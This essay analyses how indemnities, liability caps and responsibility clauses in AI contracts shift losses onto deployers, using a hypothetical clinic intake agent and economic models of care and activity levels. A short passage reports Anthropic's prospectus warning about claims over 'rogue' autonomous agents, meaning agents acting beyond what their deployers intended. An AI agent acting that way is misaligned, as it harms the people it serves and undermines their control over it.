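# Contractual strict liability in AI supply chains: its effects on care and deployment

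## Who can be made to pay when a deployed AI system does harm

Contractual strict liability is a promise in a contract to bear a loss even if the party making the promise was not at fault. In an AI supply chain, a business that licenses a model may promise the seller that it will pay for the harm its use of the model causes, including harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A business that expects to pay may check the system's work more closely or use the system less, but one that could never pay a large claim may sign and carry on as before. Which of these happens depends partly on whom an injured person can sue and on how the firms' contracts then divide the loss between them.

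### The supply chain

The *developer* builds an AI model and licenses or sells access to it. An *integrator* builds a product on that model and sells it. The *deployer* is the business that uses the system for its own tasks or to serve its own customers. The *third party* is an injured person who never agreed to the firms' terms.

Suppose a medical clinic uses an AI agent (software that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision) to question patients before they see a doctor. One company trained the language model, a second turned it into intake software, and the clinic switched it on. A patient with chest pain then ends up in the wrong queue. Authors use different names for the parties in such a chain. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider", while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the integrator, here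 the second company, and "user" for a business like the clinic.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify about 9,700 organisations that supply, finance, regulate or compete with one another. Many hold several roles at once. OpenAI, for example, does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot. The search started from 36 large model providers and missed private deals, so it probably undercounts small deployers such as clinics.

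Knowledge of the risk is spread unevenly along the chain. Reed and colleagues describe developers as knowing the limits and common failures of their models but not how customers will use them. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Deployers best understand how the model is used but may not know about failures the developer has already found. Control is divided in a similar way. A developer can retrain the model and a clinic cannot, but only the clinic decides which patients the agent handles and whether a nurse reads the transcript.

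Warnings often fail to reach the clinic. Firms keep information confidential or do not realise that they have created a risk, and some failures arise only when several firms' components interact in use. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that large business customers can have real influence over their suppliers, but a single clinic is unlikely to have much. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing the full burden on any one party makes it responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. They are writing about regulatory duties, but the objection applies equally to a contract that makes the deployer bear every loss.

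### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

An injured person needs a legal ground for making someone pay, usually *negligence*. In *Liability for Accidents*, the economist Shavell (2005) defines negligence as a rule under which an injurer pays only if his care fell below a standard that courts set, often called due care. According to *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, a claimant in English law must show that the defendant owed and breached a duty of care, and that the breach caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss.

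Under *strict liability*, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Courts apply it mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

*Product liability* makes manufacturers and certain other suppliers liable for injuries caused by defective products. In its strict form, the victim must prove a defect but not carelessness. American law has partly moved away from that form. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that a victim who alleges a defective design must now show that a reasonable alternative existed, and one who alleges a failure to warn must show that the warning was inadequate. Both tests are close to a test of negligence.

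Whether an AI system counts as a product depends on the country. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI inside a physical object but probably not pure software. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that a radiology machine with embedded AI might qualify, while a chatbot that a clinician consults might not. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive extends the definition of "product" to software and AI systems. Vos (2026), in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, still expects difficulty over online services, and describes American law as unsettled because courts disagree about whether free-speech protection shields AI producers. The developer of the same intake agent could therefore face a strict liability claim in one country and only a negligence claim in another.

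The most detailed recent guidance on negligence is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. It sets out how existing rules apply to AI, but it is expert opinion, not statute or judgment. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind the statement, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts.

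According to the statement, the duty of care weakens further up the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. The maker of a narrow medical tool may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for clinicians to spot. A&O Shearman report that a professional who uses AI without overseeing its outputs is likely to be negligent. So even before anyone signs a contract, English negligence law tends to place liability on the deployer.

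Hospitals owe their patients a heavier duty, known as a "non-delegable duty". An NHS trust that buys a faulty diagnostic tool cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, and may be liable even if it took every reasonable step. This is still not full strict liability. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain in *New tech old law part 2* that such duties are rare and make one party liable for the *negligence* of another to whom it gave the work, so on their account someone in the chain must have been careless.

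If a clinician reasonably relies on an output that turns out to be wrong, Clyde & Co expect the negligence claim against the clinician to fail, which leaves the patient to sue the firms that developed or supplied the tool. If those firms were also careful, and their software is not a product in law, the patient may recover nothing. Doctors worry about the other cases, in which they are the easiest people to sue. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports the Medical Protection Society's warning that doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes unless the law treats AI tools as products.

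Some legislatures tell courts to divide fault. For example, a 2026 Colorado law allocates it between developers and deployers in proportion to their relative fault (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 2026). The law covers discrimination suits over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, so it would not apply to an ordinary medical injury.

### What a contract between firms can change

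A contract binds the parties who agree to it. The patient has not agreed to the licence between developer and clinic, so the licence cannot reduce what either of them owes her. Lawfare notes that the duty to take reasonable care arises independently of contract, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a medical review, says that contractual allocation "cannot erase duties imposed by law". The firms can still settle between themselves who finally bears the loss.

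Suppose the agent's error costs a patient $10 million and she sues the clinic. The clinic pays, then claims a share from the developer. English law allows such a claim under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but Bishop and Richards-Gaskin warn that the contract may prevent or limit it. If the licence caps the developer's liability at one year's fees, or $60,000, the clinic recovers no more than that and bears at least $9.94 million itself.

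If she sues the developer instead and wins, the developer pays her and then claims the money from the clinic under an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses. The clinic again bears the $10 million loss, provided it has the money. An integrator between the two can fare worse than either. A&O Shearman calls this position the "squeezed middle", where a firm cannot pass on to its suppliers the liability that its customers leave with it.

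Contractual strict liability therefore makes the clinic strictly liable to the developer but gives the patient no new claim. If no firm is liable to her, she bears the loss, and the clinic pays little under its promise beyond any legal fees it agreed to cover.

Economists make a related distinction between victims who are the injurer's customers and victims who are strangers to it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses restaurants as an example. If diners knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, they would avoid the dirty ones, and the liability rule would not matter. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant cannot charge more for better hygiene, so the market gives it no reason to spend more on it. A stranger, such as a pedestrian hit by a taxi, is not a customer and so cannot press the injurer to take care by refusing to buy from it.

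The patient is a customer of the clinic and a stranger to the developer. Even as a customer, she is much like the diner who knows only the average risk, since she can hardly tell which clinics have a nurse read the agent's transcripts. The clinic is the developer's customer and can in principle treat the indemnity as part of the licence's price. Shavell remarks that buyers who know they cannot judge a risk might insist on a blanket guarantee from the seller, which would in effect make the seller strictly liable. When an AI customer indemnifies its supplier, the customer gives the guarantee instead, even though it knows less about the model.

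### Care level, activity level and the three predictions

A firm can reduce accidents by taking more care or by doing less of the risky activity. Its *care level* is how much it spends on precautions per unit of activity, such as human review of each AI output. Its *activity level* is how much of the risky activity it does, which here means how many AI systems it deploys and how heavily it uses them. For a motorist, care is how attentively he drives and activity is how many miles he drives.

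Shavell's 1980 article showed why the difference matters. Under negligence, a motorist who drives with due care owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. He has no financial reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to drive, so he will take some trips that are not worth the danger to pedestrians. Under strict liability he pays for every accident, so he considers how much he drives as well as how carefully. Similarly, negligence law gives a clinic that reviews its agent's outputs little reason to consider the remaining errors when deciding how many patients to send through the agent. A contract that makes the clinic pay regardless of fault gives it a reason to take those errors into account.

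This leads to the first two predictions about contractual strict liability, that deployers will take more care and that they will deploy less. The third concerns *judgment-proof* firms, which have too few assets and too little insurance to pay the damages they may owe. Such a firm can promise to cover any loss, but someone else bears the part it cannot pay.

All three effects can occur at once among firms that have signed the same contract. A firm that gains a great deal from its AI system, and has assets to lose, will pay for review and keep the system. A firm that gains only a little may drop the system because the gain doesn't justify either the cost of review or the risk of going without it. A firm with few assets may keep the system and skip the review, since bankruptcy limits how much it can lose from an accident. This makes the effects hard to distinguish in total accident figures.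 If AI accidents fell after contracts became stricter, the cause could be better review or fewer systems in use, and firms' promises to pay damages they can't afford would go unnoticed until someone made a large claim.

Who bears the loss also affects how much care the developer takes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that whoever bears a loss has reason to invest in preventing it, and that where several parties could each reduce the harm, a rule that spares one of them encourages that party to invest too little. Moving the whole loss to the clinic might lead the clinic to review more and the developer to test less. How good that trade-off is depends largely on how much of the risk the clinic can remove by itself.

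### Three clinics and one intake agent

In a hypothetical example, three clinics can each license the same intake agent for a year. The agent can make an error that costs a patient $10 million, and a clinic can lower the chance of that error by paying staff to review the agent's work.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Harm to the patient from one error | $10 million |
| Yearly chance of the error without human review | 4% |
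| Yearly chance of the error with human review | 1% |
| Cost of human review | $150,000 a year |
| Licence fee | $60,000 a year |
| Value of the agent to Clinic A, after the fee | $600,000 a year |
| Value of the agent to Clinic B, after the fee | $300,000 a year |
| Value of the agent to Clinic C, after the fee | $200,000 a year |

Each clinic can use the agent with review, use it without review, or not use it. Review removes three quarters of the risk. The clinic can remove the rest only by not using the agent, and the objection about knowledge and control is strongest for this remaining risk.

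The example assumes that the clinics differ only in how much they value the agent, and that each weighs a loss by its size times its probability, as the parties do in Shavell's 1980 model. It also assumes that after every error the patient has a good claim against either the clinic or the developer, so a clinic that has promised to cover all losses is always liable for the loss. The table leaves out each clinic's assets and insurance, which could change the outcome because a clinic with $500,000 in assets and no insurance cannot lose $10 million.

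## What AI contracts make deployers pay for

### A promise to pay without fault

The extent of a deployer's contractual strict liability depends on the wording of its promise. A clinic might agree to cover every claim connected with its use of an AI agent, or only claims that arise because it broke the developer's rules. The contract may cap the amount the clinic pays, and may release the clinic if the developer was at fault. Even a promise limited to rule-breaking can be strict, since a clinic can break a rule without being careless.

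Courts and legislatures impose strict liability in *tort*, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and any injured person can rely on it. A firm takes on contractual strict liability by signing a contract, and as a rule only the other party can enforce it.

A *warranty* is a promise that something is true of a product. A seller that breaks one usually has to pay even if it was careful, so liability under a warranty is also strict. But the seller normally makes the promise only to the buyer, and is liable only if the product falls short of a description. In its *Services Agreement* of May 2025, for example, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation warns that the model makes mistakes, a mistake that injures a patient may not breach the warranty.

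An indemnity resembles insurance in that one party pays another's losses when a stated event occurs. But an insurer charges a premium for each risk, spreads its losses over many customers and keeps reserves to pay them. A clinic that indemnifies a developer gets at best a lower licence fee in return. It covers one large risk and may have no reserves, and its own insurer may not pay for a liability the clinic chose to take on.

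AI contracts leave losses with the customer through three kinds of clause: indemnities for third-party claims, liability caps (usually combined with warranty disclaimers), and responsibility clauses, which make the customer answerable for what an agent does on its behalf.

### Indemnities for claims by third parties

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, require the customer to defend Anthropic against certain third-party claims and pay any resulting judgment. Some of these claims relate to "inputs", meaning whatever the customer or its users submit to the model. The others relate to use that breaks Anthropic's usage policy or a few further restrictions, such as the ban on building a competing product.

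The customer owes this indemnity whether or not it was careless. If a patient used the intake agent in a forbidden way and someone sued Anthropic over it, the clinic would have to pay, even if it had tried to prevent the misuse. The duty to defend also begins when the claim is made, so the clinic could have to pay for Anthropic's defence even if the claimant loses.

The reach of the indemnity for inputs is less clear. A patient might type her symptoms into the agent, be put in the wrong queue, and sue Anthropic. Her claim is loosely "related to" an input, because the agent was responding to what she typed. On this reading the clause covers almost every claim about an agent's errors. On a narrower reading it covers only complaints about the submitted material, for example that the clinic had no right to share her records. The narrower reading seems more natural to us as a matter of drafting,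 because the indemnity for rule-breaking use would otherwise add very little.

 Still, $10 million could depend on which reading a court or arbitrator chose.

Anthropic's terms cancel the customer's indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. The list does not include negligence, so the customer might still owe the indemnity if Anthropic had tested a model carelessly, unless the tribunal counted negligence as a violation of law.

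OpenAI used broader wording in May 2025. Its customers had to indemnify it against third-party claims related to "Customer Applications", "Customer Content" or any use that violated the agreement. A customer application is a customer's product or service that incorporates OpenAI's models, such as an intake agent, so whoever built the agent had to cover any third-party claim related to it. The clause did not require fault and made no exception for OpenAI's own misconduct, which makes it a nearly pure case of contractual strict liability.

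The reference to customer content was new. In an earlier version of the contract, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, the indemnity covered only "Input". Those terms defined "Customer Content" as both input and output. If the 2025 agreement kept that definition, the change made customers pay for claims about the model's output as well as their own input.

OpenAI has since revised the agreement again, and the indemnity's wording may have changed. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms, dates the current version to 1 January 2026.

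Only the firm that signed with the developer owes the developer an indemnity. If an integrator signed, the clinic owes the developer nothing directly, but the integrator has good reason to ask the clinic for a matching indemnity.

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numerical parameters that let other people run the model on their own machines. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models (2024) requires the user to indemnify Meta against any third-party claim arising out of or related to the use or distribution of the models. A deployer that follows every rule in the licence still owes this indemnity. Such a broad indemnity is arguably reasonable here because Meta charges most users nothing, so it cannot build the cost of the risk into a fee, and it cannot watch how they run the model or switch it off.

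Developers also indemnify customers, but for a different kind of harm. Anthropic defends paying customers against claims that its services or their outputs infringe intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a similar promise about outputs, with wide exceptions. OpenAI need not pay if the customer ignored its safety features, modified the output, or combined it with another company's product. Most useful applications combine a model with something else, so the last exception could remove much of the protection.

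Neither company's published terms include a comparable promise for physical injury. One explanation is that the developer alone chose the training data that might give rise to a copyright claim, whereas a patient's injury depends partly on how the clinic used the agent. This difference in control supports sharing the loss from injuries, but it does not explain why the customer should bear the part caused by a flaw in the model.

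### Caps and disclaimers

A clinic that has paid an injured patient may want some of the money back from the developer. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and gives no warranty that outputs are accurate. It also excludes indirect losses and limits its remaining liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply to claims for negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract.

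OpenAI's 2025 agreement has the same 12-month limit, with an exception for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) and wilful misconduct. According to ConductAtlas, the limit was still in place in 2026. The 2025 agreement excludes all liability on OpenAI's part for "beta" services (early versions for testing), so a clinic that tried out a beta agent might recover nothing.

In the clinic example, a year's fees cover only 0.6% of the loss, and the clinic might not recover even that. It first needs a legal ground for its claim, and the disclaimers remove most of the warranties it might have relied on. A tribunal might also treat the clinic's payment to the patient as an indirect loss, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

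The caps are mutual, so a customer that breaches Anthropic's terms also owes no more than a year's fees unless an indemnity applies. The cap doesn't apply to either side's indemnities, so Anthropic's liability for copyright claims against its customers is also unlimited. For a patient's injury, however, this exemption can only help Anthropic, because the customer has no indemnity that covers injuries.

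Developers have a commercial reason to keep caps this low. Even with human review, the agent in the example causes expected harm of $100,000 a year (1% of $10 million), which is more than the licence fee. A developer that bore this risk would have to charge far more, or refuse to sell to clinics whose review it could not check.

Liability caps are common across the industry. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* (Stanford CodeX, March 2025) compares AI contracts with contracts for software that customers rent over the internet, known as software as a service (SaaS). Its figures come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts.

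| Contract term | AI vendors | SaaS vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer against intellectual property claims | 33% | Not given |

The difference in vendor caps is small, which suggests that AI companies mostly carried them over from ordinary software contracts. The difference in warranties is much larger. If the first two rows describe the same set of AI contracts, at least half of those contracts cap the vendor's liability and leave the customer's uncapped.

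TermScout's database holds thousands of technology agreements, but Mack describes the AI contracts behind these percentages only as "a sampling" and gives neither their number nor their dates. Only a third of the vendors offer an intellectual property indemnity, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do, so the sample probably contains many smaller companies. The published figures also leave out the size of the caps and how often customers indemnify vendors for injuries, so they are better evidence of how little customers can recover than of what they promise to pay.

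Some terms are more one-sided than those for model access. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* cap OpenAI's total liability to a merchant at $1,000 and require the merchant to indemnify OpenAI.

### Responsibility for what an agent does

An agent can cause losses without injuring a third party, for example by ordering the wrong supplies for a clinic or paying the same invoice twice. Indemnities for third-party claims do not cover these losses, and developers have begun to write separate clauses about them.

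The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Service terms* makes users of "dots" and related agentic features responsible for the actions these agents take on their behalf. Users decide what access, authority and instructions to give the agents. They must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. They are responsible for any transactions the agents make, and must monitor the accounts and report errors to the bank or payment provider.

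The duty of oversight works like negligence, because users breach it only if they do too little. Responsibility for the agent's actions applies however careful the user was. A clinic could review everything that a sensible clinic would review and still be responsible for one bad order that it missed.

Calling the clinic "responsible" may only prevent it from blaming OpenAI for the clinic's own losses. To make the clinic repay it for a third party's claim, OpenAI would need a further promise, which the indemnity in its 2025 agreement could supply. That indemnity covered any use that violated the agreement, and a customer that fails to provide the required oversight arguably violates it. If the current agreement keeps the same indemnity, poor oversight could cost the customer far more than a year's fees.

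The rules on medical use could have the same effect. OpenAI does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Users of its ChatGPT for Healthcare product should verify its information and use independent professional judgment rather than rely mainly on the output. A clinic that let the product sort patients with no human review would probably be ignoring this instruction. Sorting patients into queues may or may not count as diagnosis, so a clinic would do well to settle this with its supplier first.

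Anthropic's commercial terms are less specific about agents but have a similar effect. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account. Before using or sharing outputs, it must also judge whether they suit its purpose and where a person should review them.

Developers are not certain that such terms will protect them. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that customers and users might bring claims over the acts of rogue agents. The company also said its contractual caps might not be "enforceable or adequate" against such claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It considered it unsettled whether an agent's act counts as a product or a service, and when such an act legally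 binds the business that deployed the agent. Companies tend to list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves against later shareholder suits, so the warning does not mean that Anthropic expects its caps to fail.

Regulators have not settled the matter either. In Free Press Journal, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejects the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw, and a clinic whose reviewers did their job would be such a user.

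### Terms that larger buyers obtain

Customers with enough business to offer can negotiate changes to a supplier's published terms. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out computing power for AI, disclosed one customer contract when it filed to list its shares. In it, CoreWeave indemnifies the customer against third-party claims over security incidents, except to the extent that the customer or its users caused them. It gives a similar indemnity for infringements of intellectual property and privacy rights. The customer does not have to show that CoreWeave was careless, so CoreWeave appears to accept strict liability towards the customer.

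Companies generally file only contracts that matter to their business, so the customer was presumably large. The contract is still a limited precedent for AI errors, because CoreWeave supplies computing power and has much more control over a leak of stored data than over a bad answer from a model that someone else runs on its machines.

The US government has obtained changes to OpenAI's own terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, approved a version of the *Services Agreement* on 30 April 2026. This version removes the customer's indemnity found in the 2025 commercial version, leaving only the word "Reserved" in its place. It keeps the 12-month cap, but the cap no longer applies to injury or death resulting from the licensor's negligence.

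The missing indemnity is weak evidence of bargaining power. The Antideficiency Act generally bars US federal agencies from committing money that Congress has not appropriated, which an unlimited indemnity would do. A private hospital could not refuse for that reason. The exception for injuries is more interesting, because a private buyer could ask for it too. But it may not be a response to AI. The sentence refers to OpenAI as "Licensor", while the rest of the agreement uses the company's name, so it probably came from a standard government form.

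Under the exception, a federal clinic could recover the full $10 million loss, rather than at most $60,000, if OpenAI's negligence caused the injury. If OpenAI had been careful, the cap would still apply. The government also remains solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate and appropriate, and it still receives the services "as is". The GSA's version therefore shifts the cost of negligence back to the developer but leaves the government with the cost of errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

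Both contracts became public for unusual reasons, and most negotiated terms stay private, so it is hard to know how often buyers win concessions like these. Customers that accept the published terms are probably smaller, so the firms that promise the most may be the least able to keep their promises.

### How close the standard terms come to strict liability

The table below applies these terms to the clinic example. It treats the clinic as the developer's direct customer and the agent as the clinic's own application. It assumes that the clinic broke none of the developer's rules and that the patient wins $10 million from whichever firm she sues. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it also assumes that the clinic pays $60,000 a year in fees.

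| Terms | Patient sues the clinic: most it can recover from the developer | Patient sues the developer: amount the clinic must repay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard terms | $60,000 | Nothing if "inputs" has the narrow meaning, $10 million if it has the broad one |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | $60,000, or more if OpenAI was grossly negligent | $10 million |
| OpenAI, federal buyers, April 2026 | $60,000, or up to $10 million if OpenAI's negligence caused the injury | Nothing |
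| Meta, Llama 3.1 licence | No fixed limit, but Meta gives no warranty and excludes indirect losses | $10 million |

Only OpenAI's 2025 wording and Meta's licence come near a general promise to pay regardless of fault. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower on its more natural reading, and the federal agreement contains no indemnity. Not every deployer, therefore, has agreed to pay for all the harm its AI system causes.

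A cap doesn't commit the clinic to pay for anything, so it costs the clinic nothing if the clinic took due care and owes the patient nothing. It starts to matter once the clinic is liable to her. Suppose both firms were careless, the patient recovers the full $10 million from the clinic, and a court would put 80% of the blame on the developer. Without a cap, the clinic would recover $8 million from the developer and bear $2 million. With the cap, it bears $9.94 million, almost five times its share, and $7.94 million of that is for the developer's fault.

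A hospital with a non-delegable duty is even closer to strict liability, because it can owe damages solely for its supplier's carelessness, and the cap stops it from recovering those damages too.

A clinic that has given a general indemnity must pay for errors whether or not a reasonable review would have caught them. Taking due care therefore does not protect it from liability, though other deployers can still protect themselves against a cap that way.

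## When liability makes a deployer more careful

The argument that liability will make a clinic more careful depends on the clinic having the money to pay if it is held liable, and on its being able to lower the risk, for example by having a nurse read the agent's transcripts. It also depends on the clinic being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one before it signs, and to refuse the dangerous one or insist on paying less for it.

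A liable clinic will be careful in its own work if it has the money to pay claims and a workable precaution to take. Its liability puts pressure on the developer only if customers also notice a bad model and act on it, because a developer that never pays for injuries otherwise loses no money on that model. We assume for now that the clinic can pay any claim in full.

### The clinic's own calculation

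If a firm must pay for harm, it gains from a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. When the precaution costs more, the firm may prefer to skip it and compensate the victims, as Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents*.

Review lowers the intake agent's expected harm from $400,000 a year (4% of $10 million) to $100,000. It saves $300,000 a year and costs $150,000, so a clinic that bears the whole loss gains $150,000 a year by paying for review. This calculation is the same for all three clinics, although they may differ on whether the agent is worth having.

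Review is worthwhile for the clinic if the clinic bears more than half of the loss, because review costs $150,000 and reduces the expected loss by $300,000. If the clinic bears the whole loss, review can be less effective than the example supposes and still pay for itself. It has to lower the yearly risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, which means catching more than 37.5% of the errors.

How much an indemnity increases the clinic's care depends on what the clinic would owe without it. If the patient could recover only from the developer and the clinic had not agreed to indemnify the developer, the clinic would save $150,000 by leaving the transcripts unread. An indemnity would then lead it to review them. But if negligence law already makes the clinic pay for errors that a reasonable review would have caught, the clinic already reviews the transcripts, because review costs $150,000 and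 saves it $300,000 in expected damages. In that case, the indemnity only makes the clinic also pay for the errors that the nurse misses.

A court hearing a negligence claim might never examine some precautions, such as how closely the nurse reads at the end of a shift or whether the clinic turns the agent off on its busiest nights. A strictly liable clinic has reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including those nobody would have thought to require. In countries where negligence law already applies to deployers, any extra care from an indemnity probably comes from these unexamined precautions.

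### When customers can see how safe a model is

Hay and Spier (2004), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked who should pay when the user of a dangerous product hurts a stranger. Their examples are lawnmowers, cars and guns. In their model many manufacturers compete, and each spends an amount *x* per unit on safety. The user spends *y* on precautions. The chance of an injury, π(*x*, *y*), falls as either of them spends more, and an injury costs the victim *d*. Apart from other production costs, which the model sets to zero, each unit in use costs society

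*x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*)*d*.

If the user pays for all injuries and the manufacturer for none, competition pushes the price down to *x*. The user's cost is then the price plus precautions plus expected damages, which is the same sum. So the user spends on precautions until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, and looks for a product with the right amount of safety built in for the same reason. A manufacturer loses customers if it skimps on safety or adds safety features worth less than they cost. The number of units sold is also right, because people buy only when the product is worth its full cost to them.

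In the intake agent example, the clinic's liability can also make the developer more careful. Suppose we add that $30,000 more testing per clinic would halve the risk that remains after review, from 1% to 0.5%, saving a liable clinic $50,000 a year. If the developer did the testing and raised its fee by $35,000, the clinic would gain $15,000 and the developer $5,000. The developer would therefore test more even though it never pays a patient, which answers the worry that a party spared from liability will invest too little in safety.

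This answer holds only if the clinic can see the testing. Hay and Spier assume that buyers observe safety perfectly when they buy and that users can pay damages. They reach a different conclusion for users who cannot pay.

An older line of argument holds that it hardly matters which firm the law or the contract makes liable. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain easily will agree on the precautions that leave them best off together, whoever bears the loss first. Hay and Spier cite earlier economists who applied similar reasoning to products that injure their own buyers. Buyer and seller bear the cost between them, so both want to keep the total down.

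A patient is not a party to the contract between developer and clinic, so the argument still holds only if the law makes at least one of those firms compensate her in full. If so, the indemnity looks like part of the price. A developer that kept the loss would raise its $60,000 fee by $100,000 and require the clinic to review. If the clinic takes the loss instead, it pays the $60,000 fee and bears the expected loss of $100,000 itself. Including the cost of review, the clinic expects to spend $310,000 either way.

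But one of the two contracts is harder to enforce. A developer that kept the loss would need to know that a nurse really was reading the transcripts, and it could hardly tell from outside the clinic. The best argument for the indemnity is that nobody needs to watch a clinic that bears the loss. The same problem arises in reverse, however, since the clinic cannot watch the developer's testing. Herbosch doubts the bargaining argument for related reasons. He notes that experiments have not confirmed the Coase theorem well, and that because AI systems are unpredictable, the parties find it harder to know what they are bargaining over.

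### When the developer's spending is hidden

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a model in which customers cannot see what the developer spends on accuracy. The customer is an expert, such as a physician, who chooses between a safe action and a risky one. For a clinic, the risky action might be to leave a patient with chest pain in the ordinary queue, and the safe one to send her straight to a doctor. Events run in this order:

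1. The developer decides privately how much to spend on raising accuracy above a publicly known baseline, and sets a price.
2. The expert sees the price but not the spending, forms an expectation about accuracy, and decides whether to buy.
3. The AI recommends an action. A reliable output is always correct, while a hallucination is correct half the time by luck.
4. The expert can pay to check the output. A check exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
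5. The expert acts. The risky action brings a gain, but in bad conditions it does a third party more harm than the gain is worth. It then also costs the expert some reputation.

Under operator liability, the expert pays for the harm. Her interests match society's when she decides, because she receives the gain and bears both the cost of checking and the harm. She therefore checks exactly when she should. If the AI is very inaccurate, she ignores it and takes the safe action. If it is moderately accurate, she checks any recommendation to take the risk. If it is very accurate, she follows it without checking, because errors are so rare that checking would cost more than it saves.

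De Chiara and colleagues illustrate this with a gain of 4, a harm of 20, a 30% chance of bad conditions and a reputational loss of 4. A check costs 0.2 and detects 80% of hallucinations. Under their formulas, these values lead a liable expert to ignore an AI that is right less than about 57% of the time, check one that is right between 57% and 95% of the time, and trust one that is right more often than that.

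Under this rule, however, the developer spends nothing on accuracy beyond the baseline. The price depends on how accurate the expert believes the system is, and spending she cannot see does not change her belief. If she paid extra on the assumption that the developer had tested the system, the developer would earn more by skipping the tests. She knows this, so she pays only for the baseline. Similarly, the clinic would gain $50,000 from the $30,000 of extra testing, but it will not pay a higher fee for testing it cannot see. A high price doesn't signal quality either, because the developer could charge the same for a poor system.

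Under developer liability, the developer now invests to reduce the damages it expects to pay. The expert can pass on the loss by following the AI's advice, so she usually checks too little, and she never checks if her reputation matters little to her. If it matters a lot, she may turn down an AI that she would have used under her own liability, because she knows she will not check it and fears the blame. Or she may adopt and check a weak AI that she would otherwise have ignored.

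Checking also weakens the developer's incentive to improve the model. If the expert's checks expose 80% of hallucinations, a developer that expects her to check gains only a fifth as much from each improvement as it would if she didn't. Better checking can therefore lead to a less accurate model, even where further investment would have been worth its cost.

De Chiara and colleagues compare the rules by the combined profits of developer and expert, which equal social welfare if damages cover the whole harm. Operator liability removes the developer's investment but gives the expert a reason to check. If she would not check even when liable, developer liability does at least as well. With the illustrative values, operator liability is better when the baseline AI is right between about 57% and 83% of the time. Above 83%, developer liability is better because the investment is worth more than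 the checks, although a liable expert would go on checking until 95%.

A better model can also make a liable clinic less careful. Review removes three quarters of the risk for $150,000, so it is worth the expense only while the unreviewed risk is above 2% a year. If a better model reduced that risk from 4% to 1.9%, the clinic would stop reviewing. Its yearly cost would fall from $250,000 to $190,000, but the risk to patients would rise from 1% to 1.9%. The indemnity would then no longer lead the clinic to review, but it would still remove the developer's reason to test.

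Some risky actions are worth taking even without advice. For these, the expert follows a favourable recommendation without checking it, whoever is liable. Developer liability therefore always does better in these cases, regardless of accuracy.

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a compromise, conditional developer liability, under which the developer pays if the expert checked the output and the expert pays if she did not. This gives her a strong reason to check, sometimes too strong, since she may check only to shift liability to the developer. The rule also fails for very accurate systems, because nobody checks them, so the developer owes nothing and stops investing. Even so, when this compromise is available, operator liability is better only in a narrow case, where the AI is moderately accurate, checking is efficient, reputation matters little, and a court cannot establish what the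 check found. De Chiara and colleagues caution that such facts are often hard to prove.

OpenAI's terms for agents contain half of this compromise. Customers must supervise their agents, but OpenAI does not take on the loss if an error gets through despite that supervision.

Splitting the loss between the developer and the expert leads to the same conflict. A larger share for the expert improves checking but reduces the developer's investment. In the clinic example, no split produces both review and extra testing, because the clinic reviews only if it bears more than 50% of the loss and, with review in place, the developer pays for the extra testing only if it bears more than 60%.

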